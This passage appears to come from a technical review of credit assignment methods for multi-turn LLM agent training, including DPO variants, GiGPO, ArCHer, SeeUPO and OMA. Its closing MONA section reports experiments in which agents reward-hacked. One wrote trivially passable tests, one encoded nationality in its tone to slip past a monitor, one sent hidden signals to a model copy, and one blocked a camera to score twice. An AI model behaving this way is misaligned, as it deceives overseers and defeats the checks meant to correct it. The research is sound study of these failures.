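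But this ratio leaves out the luck term, which is part of the reward. Subtracting one run's reward from the other's removes the shared starting value but leaves the difference in luck. Xiong and colleagues point out that a loss built from these ratios therefore doesn't always lead to the optimal policy.

Luck averages to zero, but its effect on preferences doesn't, because the logistic function is curved. Applying the function to the average difference in reward gives a $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%, probability of preferring the gamble, but averaging the function over wins and losses gives 41.5%. A weaker KL penalty makes the error worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy almost always gambles, while DPO gambles only 3% of the time.

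DPO can also favour a dangerous action. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 points 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise, for an average of −0.2. Because the shortcut usually scores higher than the safe action, a policy trained by DPO with $\beta = 1$ takes it 66% of the time, while the optimal policy takes it 23% of the time. An agent deciding whether to back up a database before editing it faces a similar choice, because in most comparisons the only visible effect of skipping the backup would be the time saved.

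The problem is milder when each run either passes or fails. If the agent makes only one decision, the action that passes more often also has the higher average reward, so DPO prefers the right action, though not necessarily with the right probability.

### Inference that assumes good luck

Reweighting whole runs has a close relative in control as inference, an approach that turns choosing actions into a problem of probability. Levine describes a model in which each step either counts as optimal or doesn't, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Assuming that every step was optimal, the model infers which actions the agent probably took. It values an action by the first of these formulas, whereas ordinary soft values use the second:

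$$Q_{\text{inference}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The formulas agree if only one next state is possible. Otherwise, a single very good outcome can dominate the result of the first formula. For a gamble with a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 0, the first formula gives $\log(0.2e^{10} + 0.8) = 8.39$ instead of the expected value of 2.

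Levine traces this to the unrealistic assumption that the agent can control chance. Assuming that the run was optimal changes the environment's probabilities along with the agent's, so a gamble appears to win 99.98% of the time instead of 20%. His correction keeps the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change, which restores the second formula and the 73% answer. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), Fu, Singh and colleagues also describe the uncorrected method as optimistic about the environment and use a corrected derivation for random transitions.

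*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) shows that the uncorrected inference method optimises a risk-seeking objective. The paper studies a family of objectives that are risk-seeking when a parameter $\eta$ is negative, risk-averse when it is positive, and approach the ordinary objective as $\eta$ approaches zero. The uncorrected method is the limit as $\eta$ approaches −1.

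| Attitude to risk | Value assigned to the gamble | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk, $\eta \to -1$ | 8.39 | 99.9% |
| Neutral, $\eta \to 0$ | 2.00 | 73.1% |
| Avoids risk, $\eta = 1$ | 0.22 | 31.5% |

Ito and Kashima also prove that the whole family has the same optimal policy when transitions are deterministic, even though the policy still chooses its actions at random. A language model writing an answer on its own can therefore sample its tokens without creating this kind of risk, which comes only from chance in the environment.

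### Learning from lucky runs

A related mistake occurs when a model learns to imitate runs with a chosen score. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions from the current state and the total reward that followed, and a user then sets a high reward as the target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail no matter how much data the model is trained on.

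In their gambling task, one action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. The training data comes from random choices among three actions, and a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, because its examples of earning 1 exclude the runs where the gamble went badly.

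Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no extra information about the environment's random responses. In the earlier example, "take the gamble" meets this condition because its runs contain wins and losses in their true proportions, but "earn 10" doesn't, because every run that earned 10 won its gamble.

Their method, ESPER, uses this result in three stages:

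1. A neural network groups the runs. Training penalises groupings that help a second network predict the environment's next state, so that the groups reflect the agent's behaviour and not its luck.
2. ESPER calculates the average reward of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the current state and this average, which replaces the reward of the individual run.

On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum average of 1.0, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent wins by making a tile worth 128, ESPER's best success rate was 81% and Decision Transformer's was 57%. Training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not help the model that relied on individual rewards. Paster and colleagues note that the problem had gone unseen because most standard tests for learning from recorded data were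 deterministic or nearly so.

### Why REINFORCE on whole runs stays unbiased

REINFORCE also uses one score for the complete run, but it estimates the gradient of the average reward directly:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The environment's probabilities disappear in the last step because they don't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. Levine derives the corresponding gradient with an entropy bonus, holding the environment fixed. Fu and colleagues give a version that uses a score for the whole trajectory.

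In the gamble example, suppose one parameter controls the choice and the policy currently gambles half the time. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the gamble and −0.5 for the safe action. One run in ten gambles and wins, contributing $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Four in ten gamble and lose, contributing nothing. The other half take the safe action and contribute −0.5 each. The average is $0.1 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which equals the gradient of the average reward. With the KL penalty included, the average update reaches zero when the policy gambles 73% of the time, where both actions earn an average of 1.62 after the penalty.

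Individual updates can still mislead. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 1.5, four out of five gambles make gambling less likely, even though gambling is better on average. The gamble's reward has a standard deviation of 4, so it takes about 64 gambles for its one-point advantage to reach two standard errors.

REINFORCE and DPO can therefore learn different policies from the same runs, each scored only once. Chance adds noise to REINFORCE's estimate of the right gradient, but it changes which policy minimizes DPO's loss.

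This result assumes that the current policy generated the runs and that the update includes only the agent's own tokens. If the algorithm treats a tool's output as text written by the model, it adds gradients for choices the agent never made, and those gradients may not average to zero.

### Does the normalising constant cancel over many turns?

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, make another argument against using DPO on multi-turn runs. They conclude that the normalising constants $Z(s)$ cannot cancel, because each constant depends on the state and two multi-turn runs pass through different states.

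This claim is too broad. Each constant corresponds to a state's value, $\beta \log Z(s)$, and with deterministic transitions the intermediate values cancel within each run, as in the telescoping identity. They still cancel with discounting here because Shi and colleagues assume that preferences depend on discounted rewards. A remainder would appear if the policy maximised discounted rewards but people compared undiscounted totals. The claim does hold when random transitions bring good or bad luck.

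Their method, DMPO, changes the penalty. Instead of comparing how two policies choose actions, it compares their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. The optimal occupancy is then

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

with a single constant $Z$ for all states. That constant still appears once per turn, so a six-turn run has two more copies than a four-turn run. DMPO removes the difference by normalising each run's score by its discounted length.

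Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be unable to produce this occupancy. In the gamble example, the formula multiplies visits to the winning state by $e^{10}$, but the environment fixes the odds at one win for every four losses. The formula is therefore wrong in the same way as reweighting whole runs. The DMPO loss, however, always gives the first turn a weight of 1, so on this one-decision problem it equals the DPO loss, and the resulting policy also gambles 41.5% of the time.

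In longer runs, DMPO gives later turns less weight. With a discount of 0.9, the weights in a five-turn run are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As the discount approaches 1, the last turn's weight rises only to 0.2, so DMPO never becomes plain DPO for runs of this length.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on a simulated shop (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks described in text (ALFWorld). Expert runs were the preferred examples. The rejected runs came from the model, and some contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards out of 1.

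| Test | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons, but most of the gains are small given that the test sets have only 134 to 241 tasks. After the researchers removed the faulty rejected runs, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for ETO, an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to whole runs. On WebShop the two were almost equal, at 0.701 and 0.698.

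The clearest difference was that DPO's performance fell quickly as the faulty rejected runs grew longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. This supports giving less weight to late turns when they are faulty, and on WebShop heavier discounting worked better with faulty runs than with clean ones. The experiments did not vary how random the environments were, so they don't show that DMPO handles chance better.

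In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that DMPO counts the discount twice and uses length normalisation without a proof that it is correct. They found no advantage for DMPO on SOTOPIA, a test of goal-directed conversation. When copies of a Llama model trained with DMPO talked to each other, their average goal score was 8.28 out of 10, compared with 8.29 for a model trained with ETO.

Ma and colleagues also point out that one session may score higher than another because the other speaker happened to be more agreeable, not because the agent spoke better. Their method restarts the conversation at the agent's mistake, which gives the other speaker less opportunity to change the result. It compares segments with equal numbers of turns, so the copies of $Z$ cancel without normalisation. But it starts from the same occupancy formula as DMPO, and a policy may be unable to satisfy that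 formula when replies are random.

### Multi-turn DPO with tool outputs

Xiong and colleagues developed multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) for models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading its output and continuing for up to six rounds. The code determines the output, so the luck term is zero and the deterministic identity applies. M-DPO adds up the log-ratios of the model's messages and leaves out the text that Python returned.

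Leaving out that text matters even though the tool is deterministic. Suppose a rejected run contains a 300-token error message. If training lowers the log-probability of each of those tokens by 0.05, their total falls by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, that drop alone raises the predicted probability of the preference from 50% to 82%, although the model's code has not improved.

The researchers compared M-DPO with ordinary DPO, which treated the entire run, including tool outputs, as the model's text. Both methods used several rounds of newly generated runs, with feedback only on the final answers. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

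| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all text | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO did better in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Leaving out tool outputs also improved KTO, a related method that learns from runs labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, in all eight comparisons. The benefit is probably real because the gains are so consistent, although some of the individual gains could be due to chance.

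Later work has kept both the masking and the assumption. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) also excludes the environment's tokens from its multi-turn DPO loss. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends M-DPO to software repair and adds a bonus for varied solutions. Its formula for a run's total reward requires deterministic transitions, so the paper assumes that code execution is deterministic. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that deterministic environments cover most practical uses of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, including mathematics and code with deterministic tests.

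That assumption is reasonable for a short calculation in Python, but less so for an agent that browses live websites, talks to customers or runs tests that sometimes fail because of timing. Paster and colleagues also point out that an environment can be effectively random because the agent sees only part of it. For example, an agent that guesses which of a program's files contains the bug can get lucky, even if the files are the same on every run.

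Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. If the seed sets in advance whether the gamble wins, the environment is deterministic, but the agent still can't see the seed. Across many seeds, the gamble's win rate against the safe action remains 41.5%, and DPO learns the same policy as before.

To correct for random replies, Xiong and colleagues describe training a network to estimate the value of each state, using it to estimate each run's luck, and adding the difference in luck to the DPO margin. In the gamble example, the predicted preference for a winning gamble over the safe action becomes $\sigma(m+8)$, and for a losing gamble it becomes $\sigma(m-2)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two actions' log-ratios. Setting $m = 1$ fits both preferences exactly and gives the optimal 73%. They left this method for future research and noted that it blurs the distinction between DPO and ordinary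 reinforcement learning. The method also brings back the value network, whose estimates were often poor in the PPO experiments.

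## Do agents learn better from credit for turns than from one score per run?

Agents usually learn better when each turn gets its own credit, as long as that credit is reasonably accurate. On simulated shopping and household tasks, GiGPO, which gives credit to each turn, succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points more often than GRPO, which gives the whole run one score. But inaccurate step labels can hurt learning, and some early agents learned less from them than from preferences between whole runs.

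### Why a turn is a natural action

Zhang reports that agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With one score for the whole run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it. If only one of the 64 turns decided the result, it would take 63 runs for the signal to match the noise, by the same calculation used earlier for tokens.

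The environment replies only when a turn ends, so its randomness enters only between turns. An agent can therefore commit to a complete message without losing any chance to react to new information, but it would lose such chances if it committed to a complete run. Treating each turn as one action also cuts the horizon in the software example from as many as 131,000 actions to 64.

Turn-level credit doesn't show which words in a turn mattered. In *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024), Wen, Wan and colleagues describe an agent that can walk to the TV, the coffee table or the kitchen. The three commands differ only at the end, but raising the probability of "Walk to kitchen" as a whole doesn't ensure that "kitchen" itself becomes more likely. Estimating a value for each token would help, but counting every token as a time step changes the problem if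 rewards are discounted. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the first token of a 20-token command receives only 38% of the command's reward, which puts long commands at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues proved that token-level and turn-level training have the same optimum if the discount applies only between turns.

### Preferences between runs and between steps

The first comparisons date from 2024 and used models that are now old, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) introduced ETO, which applies DPO to whole runs. The agent first learns to imitate expert runs, then attempts the same tasks. ETO pairs the expert's run with the agent's whenever their final rewards differ, trains on these pairs, and can repeat the process with new attempts. With Llama 2 7B, ETO raised the average reward on unfamiliar science tasks from 53.0 to 65.0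 out of 100.

Song and colleagues also tried training on pairs of single actions. The agent followed an expert's run up to some point and then chose the next action itself, and the final reward determined whether that action was labelled good. With the settings that had worked for whole runs, the average reward on WebShop, the simulated shop, fell from 67.4 to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, slightly below the 63.1 from imitation alone. The researchers suspected that the labels were inaccurate. The final reward is weak evidence about a single action, because it also depends on everything that happens afterwards.

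Preferences between whole runs also worked better than step-level preferences for robots. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers scored each run on whether it succeeded, how well it met the requirements of each stage, and how probable it was under the policy. They applied the DPO loss to the sum of the log-ratios over all the steps. In real-world tests across 30 tasks, the robot succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO on step-level preferences and 32.3% for imitation alone. The researchers said the whole-run method avoided noise in the judgements of individual steps.

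Better step labels reversed this pattern. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the ETO paper, introduced a method called IPR. IPR scores each step by having a fixed copy of the imitation-trained agent continue from it five times and averaging the final rewards. If the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a set margin, and its run also earns a lower final reward, IPR trains the agent to prefer the rest of the expert's run to the rest of its own. The loss combines these comparisons with comparisons of whole runs and further imitation of the expert.

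The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | WebShop | Database queries | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO, final rewards | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| PPO, step rewards | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| ETO, whole-run pairs | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR, whole-run and step pairs | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

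IPR beat ETO on every test. The extra imitation doesn't explain its lead, because a version of IPR without the step comparisons scored only 66.4 on WebShop. But the ETO and IPR scores are each the best of several training rounds, and IPR's WebShop score ranged from 63.6 to 71.3 across rounds. With test sets of 134 to 200 tasks, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The step labels were still imperfect. On WebShop, IPR's estimates agreed with a hand-written scoring rule on at most 82% of the pairs. The extra continuations also made training take three times as long as with ETO. A learned reward model could replace them, but this lowered the WebShop score from 71.3 to 68.9.

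### ArCHer and the value of a turn

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses two levels of training. At the upper level, a network called a critic estimates the value of each state and each complete message. At the lower level, REINFORCE trains the model that writes the tokens, and every token in a message gets that message's advantage.

One of their tests was Twenty Questions, in which the agent loses a point for every question until it guesses a hidden word. Suppose the critic predicts that the agent will lose eight more points. The agent asks whether the word is an animal, and the two answers are equally likely. The critic would predict a further loss of four points after a yes and six after a no, an average of five. The agent also loses one point for asking, so the question's value is −1 − 5 = −6 and its advantage is −6 − (−8) = 2. The critic averages over both answers, so the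 agent gets no extra credit for a lucky one.

ArCHer's critic can learn from old runs because it predicts each state's value from the reward and value that follow, without waiting for the run to end. ArCHer therefore reuses its data, while PPO collects new runs for each update. With a GPT-2 policy of about 100 million parameters, ArCHer reached an average score of −17 on Twenty Questions with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000.

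Much of this hundredfold gain may come from reusing data rather than from turn-level credit. When Zhou, Zanette and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded runs instead, ArCHer scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating only the highest-scoring runs. With a different choice of learning rules, ArCHer scored −20, the worst possible result. Wen and colleagues objected that ArCHer's several value networks need extensive tuning and that their errors can accumulate.

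Theory favours estimating values for turns over estimating them for tokens. ArCHer derives an upper bound on the error in the estimated advantages, and this bound is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one, where $\gamma$ is the discount per turn and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

### GiGPO and repeated states

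*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents GiGPO, which gives credit to turns without a critic or extra continuations. An agent attempting the same task several times often reaches the same state more than once, so GiGPO can compare what the agent did each time. For example, it can compare the agent's actions in two runs that reach the same page of search results. In the paper's household experiments, more than 65% of states recurred.

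The advantage of an action is

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

The first term compares the run's reward with the average for its group, as in GRPO. The second compares the discounted reward that followed the action with the average for all actions taken from the same state. The weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose an agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it for a reward of 1. In another run, it moves on to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per turn and no division by the standard deviation, the three choices on the results page get these advantages:

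| Choice | Discounted reward | Step advantage | Run advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Open the right item | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.50 | +0.86 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −1.04 |

GiGPO ranks the choices correctly, but it still reinforces opening the wrong item because that run eventually succeeded. Without the discount, both clicks in the successful run would have a return of 1, and GiGPO would rank them equally.

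Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with eight runs per task. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. ALFWorld's household tasks can take up to 50 turns.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value network | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
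| GiGPO, dividing by spread | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, no division | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

Comparing GRPO with GiGPO tests turn-level credit more directly than the ArCHer comparison does, because both methods used the same settings and number of runs. GiGPO's calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of roughly six minutes. Removing either term of GiGPO's advantage made the agent clearly worse, so the score for the whole run was still useful.

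GiGPO depends on finding identical states. If none recur, its second term is zero and the method becomes GRPO. Small differences between pages, such as a changing advertisement, could prevent a match. Two visits to the same page can also differ in ways that matter, because an agent that has already tried the wrong item is more likely to choose the right one. *State2State* (2026) used GiGPO to test whether a preparatory stage of training still helps agents that later receive finer credit.

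### SeeUPO and updating the last turn first

A group average is a good baseline for a run's first turn but a poor one for later turns. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time from the start but 90% of the time after a good first turn. If its second turn then guarantees success, that turn's true advantage is 0.1, but subtracting the group average gives 0.5. The extra 0.4 averages out in plain REINFORCE, but clipping can prevent that.

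Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *SeeUPO* that GRPO, which combines PPO's clipping with a group baseline, loses PPO's usual guarantee of steady improvement because of this bias. GSPO also lacks this guarantee over several turns, and PPO has it only if its value network is exactly right. The paper also lists RLOO as having no multi-turn guarantee, arguing that agent tasks seldom have the undiscounted rewards it requires. That objection is weaker, because many agent tasks have a single final reward that needs no discount.

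SeeUPO treats each turn as if a separate agent were responsible for it. It updates these agents from the last turn to the first, so each one learns to work with later agents that have already improved. The soft Bellman equations similarly work backwards from the end of a response. Hu, Fu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with several turns, updating in this reverse order leads to the best overall policy. In their experiments, it also worked better than the other orders they tested.

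The researchers tested SeeUPO on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two benchmarks for agents that use tools over several turns. Averaged across both, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SeeUPO solved 60.8% of tasks per attempt and 72.9% in at least one of four attempts. They report relative improvements over existing algorithms of 43 to 55% for this model and 24 to 42% for Qwen2.5, an older model of the same size. Some of the competing runs collapsed during training, so these figures reflect greater stability as well as better credit assignment.

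### How run length changes a run's influence

Another problem with training one turn at a time is that long runs count more than short ones, because many systems make each turn a separate training example. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which one attempt succeeded in 14 turns and another failed after 50. The failed attempt supplied 78% of the training examples and 80% of the tokens.

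This affects training in two places. First, the average reward over examples is 14/64, or 0.22, although half of the runs succeeded. Second, the longer run contributes more terms to the loss. Outcome-Mass Alignment (OMA) corrects the average by counting each run once, and the loss by giving each run the same total weight. The table shows the effect of each correction on GRPO, in percent of tasks solved.

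| Task and model size | Plain GRPO | Corrected average only | Equal weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 73.4 | 38.3 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 74.2 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.6 | 58.6 | 52.3 | 70.3 |
| WebShop, 3B | 64.8 | – | – | 57.0 |

Correcting only the average did serious harm on ALFWorld, and simple arithmetic suggests why. With the uncorrected average of 0.22, the successful run has an advantage of +0.78 on each of its 14 turns, and the failed run has −0.22 on each of its 50. The totals are about +11 and −11, so the error in the average partly offsets the error of giving longer runs more weight. Raising the average to 0.5 changes the totals to +7 and −25, and the failed run dominates the update. Giving each run equal weight then restores the balance.

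OMA helped most on ALFWorld because failures there often continue to the 50-turn limit, while successes end early. On WebShop, successes and failures are closer in length, and the results were mixed. Small differences are hard to interpret because the main experiments used one training run per setting. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO solved 65.6% of WebShop tasks in the main experiment but averaged 47.3% in two later runs. The gain on ALFWorld persisted in two further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, where OMA raised the average success rate from 70.3% to 86.3%.

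Better credit within a run and fairer weights between runs are separate improvements. On ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter model, GiGPO alone reached 88.3%, and adding OMA raised this to 89.8%. Not every system weights runs equally. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues describe AsyncWebRL, which makes a run's weight proportional to its number of turns, so that long failures count more and the agent learns to finish quickly.

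### When a step's credit cannot be known

A step's effect can be measured directly by returning to the state before it, taking a different action and comparing the results. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the step's credit if both branches start from the same state and follow the same rules from then on. That credit depends on which alternative the step is compared with and how well the agent acts afterwards. For example, a step may look good compared with a random action but poor compared with the best one.

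Restoring an earlier state is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible elsewhere. Feeding the earlier text back into the model doesn't restore a website, a database or a person's mood, so an agent that has emailed a customer cannot find out how they would have reacted to a different message.

Asking a language model to judge each step avoids this problem, but the judge only predicts the step's effect. Zhang treats scores from judges, critics and learned step scorers as substitutes for credit unless researchers check them against real continuations. In an audit of 42 credit-assignment methods, 32 were designed to deal with the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps.

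Collecting more records doesn't always help either. Zhang proves that if the text of a run leaves out something that influenced both the action and the result, the records may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent fills in a web form that comes in two equally common versions. It can see which version it has, but the log doesn't record this. The agent always clicks "Submit" on version 1 and "Save" on version 2, and it always succeeds. Here are two ways the website might work:

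| | Submit on version 1 | Save on version 1 | Save on version 2 | Submit on version 2 | Effect of Save compared with Submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Works | Works | Works | Fails | +½ |
| Second world | Works | Fails | Works | Works | −½ |

In the first world, "Save" always works and "Submit" works half the time, and in the second it is the other way round. The two worlds produce identical logs because the agent never tries "Save" on version 1 or "Submit" on version 2. No method that uses only the logged text, actions and results can tell them apart, however many runs it has. Restoring the same form and clicking the other button would show which world the agent is in.

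The example depends on the agent seeing something that the log omits. If the log contains everything the agent saw, and the agent sometimes tries each action in the same situation, its choice is random given the log and the actions can be compared fairly. The risk of an unfair comparison is greater when training uses other people's demonstrations or when a judge reads a shortened transcript.

### MONA and approval in place of outcomes

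The methods so far try to identify which steps led to a high final reward. But if the reward is flawed, better credit can help an agent find a plan that exploits it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking by deliberately changing which policy is best. In this kind of hacking, two or more steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

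MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval of the step. The overseer considers whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task but doesn't wait to see what happens. Training passes no later reward back to earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

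Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, earning one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

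In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

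The third setting was a small grid in which the agent earned one point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one of the blocks and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

The overseer's approval protects against reward hacking only if it doesn't depend on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the approval with the results a fixed copy of the model got when it made the decision from each summary. The agent soon learned to send the copy hidden signals, and the reward hacking returned. IPR's step rewards also come from sampled continuations, so they would weaken this protection.

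MONA can reduce performance because the agent gives up good plans along with bad ones if the overseer cannot see their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Poor approval can also leave the agent unable to finish the task. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid, the agent needed to plan further ahead to succeed, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

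MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. Larger steps leave more room for such tricks, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In 2025 they favored better monitoring over MONA for existing systems, and proposed MONA for future agents whose plans people could no longer reliably evaluate.
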